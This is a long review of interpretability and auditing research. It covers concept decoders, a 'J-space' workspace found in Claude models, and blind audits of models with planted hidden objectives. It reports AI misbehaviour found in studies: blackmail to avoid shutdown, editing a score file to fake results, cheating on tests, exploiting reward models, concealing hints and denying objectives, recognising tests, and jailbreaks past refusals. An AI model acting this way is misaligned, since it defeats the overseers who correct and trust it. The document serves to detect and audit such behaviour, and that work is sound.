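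The researchers measured readability by the automated interpretability score of 400 random entries. They also measured coverage by finding the single entry that best identified each user attribute. Both measures improved with training data and levelled off at around 100 million tokens. The tool's entries scored higher than those of SAEs trained on the same text when there were fewer than 36 million training tokens, but SAEs that kept 50 entries per token scored higher when there were more.

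SAEs trained to preserve Llama's output instead of its activations also levelled off. The researchers suggest that prediction may be too easy a goal, which would leave the encoder little to learn from once it has found the most useful information. They used the version trained on 72 million tokens for all the main tests. None of these comparisons included a dictionary of random directions. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, such a dictionary scored nearly as high on interpretability as a trained one.

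Accuracy on the two held-out user attributes also generally rose with training data. The main baseline was LatentQA, a decoder that reads the full activations with no bottleneck. The tool did worse than LatentQA at first but roughly matched it from 36 million tokens onwards. A version with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly, so the list has to be learned together with the decoder. This joint training improves accuracy, but the decoder can then learn to use the entries in ways that no label describes.

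### Tests of what the model conceals

One group of tests used jailbreaks to get round Llama's refusals. Llama often fails or refuses to describe afterwards what it did. Huang and colleagues combined 50 harmful requests with three known jailbreaks. They gave the decoder activations from the prompt but not from the response, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. An answer counted only if it named the harmful action. For comparison, they asked Llama itself, both about its own conversation and about a transcript of it.

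On average, the tool did better than LatentQA and direct questioning. Its clearest success was on a trick called Dream, where it named the action 50% of the time and every other method was below 30%. On another trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the tool's score, even though the decoder had never been trained on uncompressed activations. The list there was leaving out information in Llama's activations that the decoder could read. Keeping 32 entries per token instead of 16 also helped, but 64 sometimes hurt.

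The researchers tried three phrasings of the question and reported the best result for each method and trick. This treats the methods equally, but it may inflate all their scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewordings shifted the scores of similar question-answering decoders by about 10% in either direction.

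For the secret hints, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers that it couldn't recall, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th. They then put the answer in the prompt and told Llama to hide the hint and pretend to have worked the number out. When asked about shortcuts, Llama tended to give a clever but made-up calculation. The decoders revealed the hint much more often. But the best result came from the tool with its bottleneck removed, which leaves no list of concepts to inspect, and LatentQA was a close second. With 16 entries per token, the tool only began to succeed at 72 million tokens of training.

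The last test was whether the decoder could name a concept implanted in Llama's activations. For each of 58 concepts, such as "trumpets", the researchers computed the difference between Llama's activations on a passage about the concept and on an unrelated passage. They added this difference to the activations for the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The decoder named the right concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did. Performance with the bottleneck improved with training and eventually matched performance without it.

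### Whether the decoder reads the model or its prompt

In the hint test, the concealed fact is written in the prompt, so an auditor who has the prompt could just read it. Several of the decoder's sampled answers repeat the prompt's phrase "top-secret shortcut", but recovering that phrase from the activations doesn't show that Llama relied on the hint. The researchers established this reliance separately, by checking that Llama couldn't answer without the hint. A better test would include prompts with a hint that Llama doesn't use. Huang and colleagues also don't say how often the decoder reports a shortcut when there is none.

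In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder of the LatentQA type on the same Llama model and asked it for facts about the subject of a text, such as a country's currency. The decoder and an ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the text both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact. The researchers then trained a third model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to ordinary Llama, which did about as well as the decoder on most of the tasks. They also found that when a decoder has learned facts that the studied model hasn't, its answers tend to come from its own knowledge.

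The jailbreak test partly controls for this, because one baseline was Llama reading the transcript as an outsider. But that baseline can refuse to discuss the harmful content, and a decoder's fine-tuning may make it less likely to refuse. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post about decoders without a bottleneck, reports that one of them gave answers more readily when it received no activations. In the post's test of predicting neighbouring tokens in a model's reasoning, however, the decoder beat a language model that read the same tokens (0.38 against 0.30 for the next token, and 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous one). Activations can therefore improve a decoder's answers, but each test needs its own control to show whether they do.

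The implanted concepts and the user attributes are more convincing. "Hi." contains nothing about trumpets, and the message about hormones doesn't mention the user's gender, so the decoder can't succeed by recovering the words at those positions.

### What the decoder reads and what the labels convey

Huang and colleagues call the tool's explanations auditable because anyone can trace an answer to a small set of concepts and inspect them. A companion post, *scalable end to end interpretability*, goes further, saying sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. Both claims hold only if the labels accurately describe what the decoder reads.

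The decoder reads learned vectors with strengths. Suppose an entry is active on all medical questions, with strength 1 if Llama represents the user as a woman and 2 if it represents the user as a man. The decoder could use the strength to answer a question about the user's gender correctly, but an auditor who saw only the accurate label "medical questions" would find no basis for the answer. Concept bottleneck models have the same leakage problem, and a combination of entries could also carry hidden information. Freezing the encoder in the second stage stops it from developing a new code for the questions, but the decoder can still learn to use any hidden information encoded during the first stage.

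"Jeff" and "Luis" are a mild real example. Someone who saw those labels might guess that the user is a man, but might equally conclude that Llama was representing two people with those names. Another example comes from the implanted concept "Fibonacci". A sampled decoder answer correctly described the Fibonacci sequence, while a label sampled from the 16 entries nearest to the implanted direction was about a symbol in array-like structures. Another of the 16 labels may have fitted better. Although the decoder gave good answers, the tool's labels were relevant less often than the SAE's in this test, and the researchers accept that standard SAEs may remain the best dictionary for studying a model's activations.

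The researchers checked the labels by comparing them with surprising answers from the decoder. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active entries had a label that began "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts" and also included references to future events. The researchers regard this as independent evidence because a different procedure wrote the label. The evidence is weak because a label that covers full stops and the future would fit many texts. They don't say how often the entry is active on harmless requests, and the entry was active in almost every refusal whether or not the decoder mentioned the law. They acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why a model refused.

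A second case has better support. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related entries were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects these errors, which is evidence that Llama uses this information. But that work tested neurons rather than entries in the decoder's list, and nobody removed the date entries to see whether the decoder's answer changed.

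Huang and colleagues concede in their discussion that training makes the concepts legible to the decoder, which they call a "(very rough)" proxy for a human. The companion post suggests putting a person in the decoder's place, or rewarding the system when its output helps a person (or a language model standing in for one) answer correctly. Either change would directly train the system to produce readable lists.

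Another remedy is to use text as the bottleneck. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in ordinary text and another rebuilds the activation from the description, so there is no separate label. The text could still contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's meaning.

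But a readable text can be informative and still be wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent accounts with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time. More training may not fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran auditing tests, including one of whether a hint had misled the model, and found that extended training can hurt performance on some of them.

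### An experiment that would decide it

The decisive test for Predictive Concept Decoders would give the labels and strengths of the active entries to a separate language model, along with the question but without the prompt or the activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses this arrangement for a tool that turns activations back into text. Its question-answering model receives only the recovered text and the question. The quantity of interest would be

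$$\text{label gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{decoder with vectors}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{reader with labels})$$

The reader should also answer using labels from unrelated prompts, to show how much it can guess from the question alone. If it did far better with the right labels, and as well as the decoder, the labels would be enough to support the answers. A large gap between the reader and the decoder would be harder to interpret, because the labels might describe the entries badly.

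Deleting entries would help separate these explanations. If an experimenter removed "Jeff", "Luis" and every other entry whose label suggests a man, and the decoder still answered "male", its answer would have to rest on something the labels don't convey. Deleting the same number of unrelated entries would show how much any deletion impairs the decoder.

Another control would be to choose the encoder's directions at random, freeze them, and train only the decoder. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with the concept layer of image classifiers. If the decoder still answered well, its accuracy would not be evidence for the concepts.

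## The sparse workspace found inside Claude models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that training produced something like a sparse workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. Nobody designed this workspace or set a limit on its size, whereas the designers of a Predictive Concept Decoder limit it to passing on 16 entries per token. The researchers, who borrow the idea from global workspace theory, found a small, changing set of word-like variables that the models rely on for reporting and multi-step reasoning, while much of their other processing does not depend on it. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

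### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. A nudge to a hidden state in the middle of the network changes the hidden states in the top layer, at the same token and at later ones. If the nudge is small, the change at the top is roughly proportional to it, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The Jacobian lens uses the average of this table:

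$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the top-layer hidden state at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then score every token in the vocabulary, as the model does at its top layer:

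$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ holds the weights for all the tokens and "norm" is a standard rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging over many passages matters because a direction can have an unusual effect in one of them. Suppose a direction stands for spiders. In a question about the number of legs, a nudge along it raises the score of "eight" by 3 and "spider" by 1. In 99 other passages, it raises "spider" by 1 and leaves "eight" unchanged. Someone who looked only at the question would label the direction "eight". Over all 100 passages, the nudge raises "spider" by an average of 1 and "eight" by 0.03.

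Two older tools also turn hidden states into words. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that the middle layers already use the top layer's format. Its word lists are mostly noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns a map that predicts the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer and miss the steps before it. On prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found the step more reliably than either. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the output about twice as much on two-step questions.

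The method computes each direction from a token, which also serves as the direction's name. This avoids the separate labelling procedure that causes trouble for SAEs and Predictive Concept Decoders. But the name describes what the direction tends to make the model say, while an auditor usually wants to know what the activation represents in a particular text.

### A limit on how many words are active

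An activation lies in the J-space if a few word directions add up to it, with no negative coefficients:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for token $i$, $S$ is the set of active tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25.

Like an SAE's dictionary, the J-space limits only how many directions can be active at once. It isn't a narrow channel inside the network, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, and the word directions together may span the whole activation space. With ten directions in ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, the J-space would be ten rays from the origin when $k = 1$ and 45 flat wedges between pairs of rays when $k = 2$. The wedges point in many directions, but most points in the space lie on none of them.

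A search algorithm approximates each real activation with a nearby point in the J-space, leaving a remainder. In the layers where the lists make sense, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. Random directions are the right control, given how well random dictionaries did in the comparison by Rocchi and colleagues. The researchers also concede that the split isn't unique, because the word directions are numerous and correlated, and they call the choice of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary".

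The researchers estimated the workspace's capacity by adding word directions until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically reached this point at about 25 directions in layers from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the count is near zero, and in later layers the word lists mostly give the next token.

However, the top 25 words in a readout don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present (ranked among the top 25) at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few, including animals the list hadn't reached yet. The words seem to represent the category jointly. An auditor who finds "whale" in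 a readout therefore can't conclude that the text mentioned a whale, or even that the model distinguishes whales from sharks at that point.

### Swapping words to change a report

The main intervention exchanges two words inside an activation. If $V$ contains the directions for the two words, the researchers compute

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The two numbers in $c$ measure how much of each word the activation contains. The matrix $V^{\dagger}$ extracts these numbers, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

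In the first test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. After they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

That could be true of any direction that encodes the concept. So the researchers recorded each concept's activation in another way, from prompts that ask the model to talk about the concept, and split the activation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. When both parts were scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant word coordinates at their normal values,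 so even this small effect had passed through the J-space.

This comparison is partly circular. The lens selects directions for their average effect on the words a model produces, so changing the model's activity along them should alter its output more than an equally large change elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between the readouts and verbal report is built in. The experiments on reasoning are more informative because they swap a word other than the answer.

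### Deliberate control

Instructions can change the J-space without changing the text the model writes. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "orange" topped the readout at a token in the middle of "crookedly". When it was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying, "nine" appeared in its middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without these instructions, the target words appeared in almost no trials.

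This control is crude, since on tasks like these two, mentioning a concept had nearly the same effect as telling the model to focus on it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task reduced its presence below that level, but telling the model not to think about it hardly did. The answer to a silent sum also reached the top five less often when the model had to keep a concept in mind at the same time (72% of trials) than when the sum was the only extra task (95%).

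The researchers also tested whether the instruction changes only the J-space. They told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the readouts, but the output of a probe for Python code, applied only to the activation outside the J-space, hardly changed. The instruction had added a label without changing how the model encoded the code itself. Across four kinds of property, the probe output shifted by three to six standard deviations for text that really had the property, and by about one or less for imagined cases.

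### Silent reasoning and reuse

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which the prompt never names. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the unnamed concept with a random one from the same category produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

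The later layers probably compute the answer from the intermediate word, because swapping that word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" already contained some "eight".

The researchers again built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of this representation redirected the answers to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which had most of the variance, redirected only 28%, or 6% when the J-space coordinates were held fixed. This is good evidence that the model uses the J-space part, if the standard for use is that changing the part changes the output in a way that can be predicted beforehand.

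A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. When the researchers applied the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in several prompts, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Countries accounted for 42 of the 76 successes, from 48 trials, while none of the 48 trials with number words succeeded at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match the representations it works with. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for an auditor.

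### What goes on without the J-space

A test on eight passages, each in a language that the text never names, shows most clearly that a concept can be present without the model using it. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so an auditor who saw "Spanish" there could not tell whether the model was using it.

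In other cases, the model uses information although the corresponding word is missing from the readouts. When Sonnet 4.5 continued fixed-width text, it broke lines in roughly the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke lines.

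The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage. On school maths problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replace some of the internal ones.

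### Signs that a model recognises a test

In a scenario from earlier research, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down the same day. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

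The researchers removed the model's directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words, then ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The researchers compared it with the unaltered model, not with one that had lost directions for the same number of unrelated words, so some of the 13 attempts might be due to general disruption.

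A simpler tool scores how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear relative to 100 unrelated words. On transcripts from Opus 4.6, a later Claude model, this score generally agreed with a natural language autoencoder. A position that the autoencoder's descriptions flagged as recognising a test had an 85% chance of scoring higher than an unflagged one. But both tools are fallible, and the autoencoder's descriptions can be fluent and wrong, so their agreement doesn't prove the score is accurate. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was clear on eight. However, only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with users. The score can help compare versions of a test, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular conversation is a test.

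### Two models trained to misbehave

The first of these models, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its training began with synthetic documents describing the cheats, continued in coding environments where it learned to use them, and ended with safety examples that removed part of the bad behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to the version from each stage and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. These words were common in all three versions and almost absent from a normal model.

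The words were already common after the model trained on the documents, before it had learned to cheat in the coding environments. They became more common after training in those environments and less common after the safety training. An auditor who found them would have good reason to investigate, but they could reflect what the model had read, what it was disposed to do, or both. They appeared only on coding prompts, so an audit without such prompts would have missed them.

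The second model, from Marks and colleagues, had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this from users. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favour chocolate. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for recipe requests, questions about the model itself and unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or in the trained model when it was read with the logit lens.

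In both cases the researchers knew the model's objective beforehand. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that they needed models whose goals they knew to be corrupted. They also counted words that fitted those goals. This shows that the objective leaves a trace that can be found, which is particularly useful on prompts where the output looks normal. It doesn't show that someone who didn't know the objective would pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list that also contains "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Marks and colleagues had built the second model for that harder test, in which the auditors don't know what it is hiding.

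The examples from real safety checks have a similar weakness. When Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens output as it typed the false values. But the transcript already shows the edit. On four of six transcripts, an automated investigator with the lens did about as well as one with a natural language autoencoder, but the task was to judge prewritten claims, and the right answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder.

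Developers can also change what the readouts contain. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever a question interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. In cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common in the J-space. Removing 176 directions for such words brought the score back to 0.22, so the directions affected behaviour in these cases. On a second set of tests, removing 63 directions undid less of the improvement.

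### What the lens misses

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" shows up as two words that a reader has to combine. The researchers tried an extension that averages the activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It handled longer words much better, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

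Even a complete list of words would not show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to several. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and others are easy to read too much into. When they told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials, compared with 17% before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic writes that it is as though Claude recognises its own lapse, but the paper is more cautious and says the words might be a response to the instruction rather than the failure.

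In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or an average linear map to the distant top layer may be unable to decode them. The lens averages local approximations of a nonlinear network, so it gives no bound on its error for a new prompt, and all the claims above about use rest on measured success rates.

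The most serious gap is the processing that bypasses the J-space. For the sum $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in order, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changes the answer to 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. When the researchers diagrammed the whole calculation, most of the influence on the answer came through the unnamed remainder. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

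### Outside commentary and replication

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated units, since the same neurons also carry everything else. The brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They also suspected that redundant words inflated the figure of 25 concepts, and the experiments with word lists later supported this.

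In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names in various proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the mixture smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the model, they switched abruptly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. This measurement doesn't depend on the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at this depth. But the rest of the activation also came to favour one country or the other, though slightly later and less sharply, so the effect isn't specific to the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated. Whether this bears on consciousness depends on contested theories, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective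 experience.

Anthropic invited this commentary, and the two neuroscientists wrote it after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, provides a more direct check. His contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has also released its code, and anyone can try the lens on open models through the website Neuronpedia. These efforts can show whether the method works outside Claude, but they can't confirm the audits of Claude itself, because its weights are not public. Failing to find a workspace in a small open model would also be hard to interpret, because Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space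 depends on a model's size.

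## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviours

Marks and colleagues built their model with a hidden objective for a blind audit, in which one group of researchers trains a behaviour into a model and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, researchers can count how often auditors succeed and compare their tools. With an ordinary model, researchers have no known answer, so they can't check whether auditors missed something or whether a hidden motive they report is real.

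### Anthropic's auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents claiming that reward models make 52 particular errors, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, leaving the other five out of this training.

The model practised 47 of the 52 behaviours, but it also exploited errors it had not practised on. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models rate them highly, so this is good evidence that it had learned a general objective to do whatever reward models rate highly, rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, the red team trained the model never to admit its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

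Four teams then investigated the model, with differing access to it and its data. One team received no training data, while the others could search a representative sample. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its root cause and list all the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The teams chatted with the model and found many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also began its reply with the opening words of a private note about what not to mention, and it sometimes continued the note by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

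Three teams explained the behaviour correctly and identified the 52 errors, but the team without training data failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the small set of training documents about reward models. They could then read the errors in those documents or prompt the model to list everything it could about reward models.

### What the SAE features contributed

A single researcher had the fastest success, using an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the features that became active. One was most active on training passages about errors in reward models.

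The sentence and the documents both concern unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so a search engine might connect them too. Anthropic's researchers tested this with a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. Given the same sentence, it found the documents as well as the SAE had. The SAE was therefore a useful route to the training data, but a much simpler tool would have worked. The researchers had at first thought that the SAE had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

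The SAE had a clearer advantage in a further test. Searching the training data with one of the model's chocolate omelette recipes returns only other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features about errors in reward models were active alongside features about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and found that they were a cause of the model adding chocolate. This meets the standard for use, and it connects the documents to a specific behaviour, which a search can't do.

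However, the researchers already knew the objective when they ran this test. Auditors who didn't would have to notice the relevant features among those about cooking and realise why they mattered. In the blind part of the game, auditors saw signs of the objective in the model's behaviour and identified it from training data, which the features helped them find. Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice. It also advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents.

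### AuditBench and its automated investigator

Human auditors can do a blind audit of a model only once, because afterwards they know which behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a language model agent that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones. They also built 56 models to audit, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and four training recipes. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

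Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations that found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked. In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for transcript-trained ones. The researchers therefore added training against confession. An automated attacker provoked confessions, and a language model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. The researchers trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies and the other half with KTO, a stronger procedure that also penalised the original confessions. In the March figures, KTO reduced confessions to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained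 ones.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and each configuration includes at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent has to name ten behaviours that the target might have. A run succeeds if a language model judges that any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. Each configuration has 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs in total.

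For the SAE tool, the researchers used an open SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model. They ran each target on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 most active entries at every token. Another language model removed entries about low-level matters such as syntax and discarded tokens whose entries had no common theme. The agent received the automatic descriptions of the remaining entries.

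This set-up has two disadvantages the omelette test lacked. The agent can't request features from its own conversations with the model, so it can't inspect the model's internals as the odd behaviour occurs. The SAE also learned its features before the behaviours existed, so it may not have suitable ones for them.

### Success rates by tool

The best tools take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent receives all the results.

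| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Basic versions of the same three | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools read or change the model's activations: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same training against confession. After KTO, agents with these tools did worse than agents that could only chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained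 models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

SAEs were among the weaker tools in this group. Sheshadri and colleagues report that they gave little benefit on any type of model. SAEs helped most on a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. This is a success for named features, because the agent used them to choose its questions. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

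Scaffolded user sampling helped the agent audit the model that praises Anthropic staff, but none of the five tools did. When sampled this way, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different laboratories. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with the weaker protection.

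The success of the leading tools also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about itself tends to produce more of them, so text completion is especially revealing. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

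### Good evidence that didn't help the agent

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that agents don't use their tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. On the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, agents with the basic version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Much of scaffolding's advantage may therefore come from doing the work for the agent.

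Tools can also distract the auditing agents. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and agents pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test for behaviours the summaries suggested, such as self-preservation.

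The third problem matters most for sparse features. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is very close to the right subject, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An accurate feature name identifies a topic, but an auditor still has to work out what the model does with that topic. Someone who already knows the behaviour can see this easily, so checks that score features against the known behaviour probably overstate how useful the features are.

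Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding could matter less as agents improve. The results are therefore better evidence of how the tools compare for this agent than of the most anyone could learn from SAE features.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

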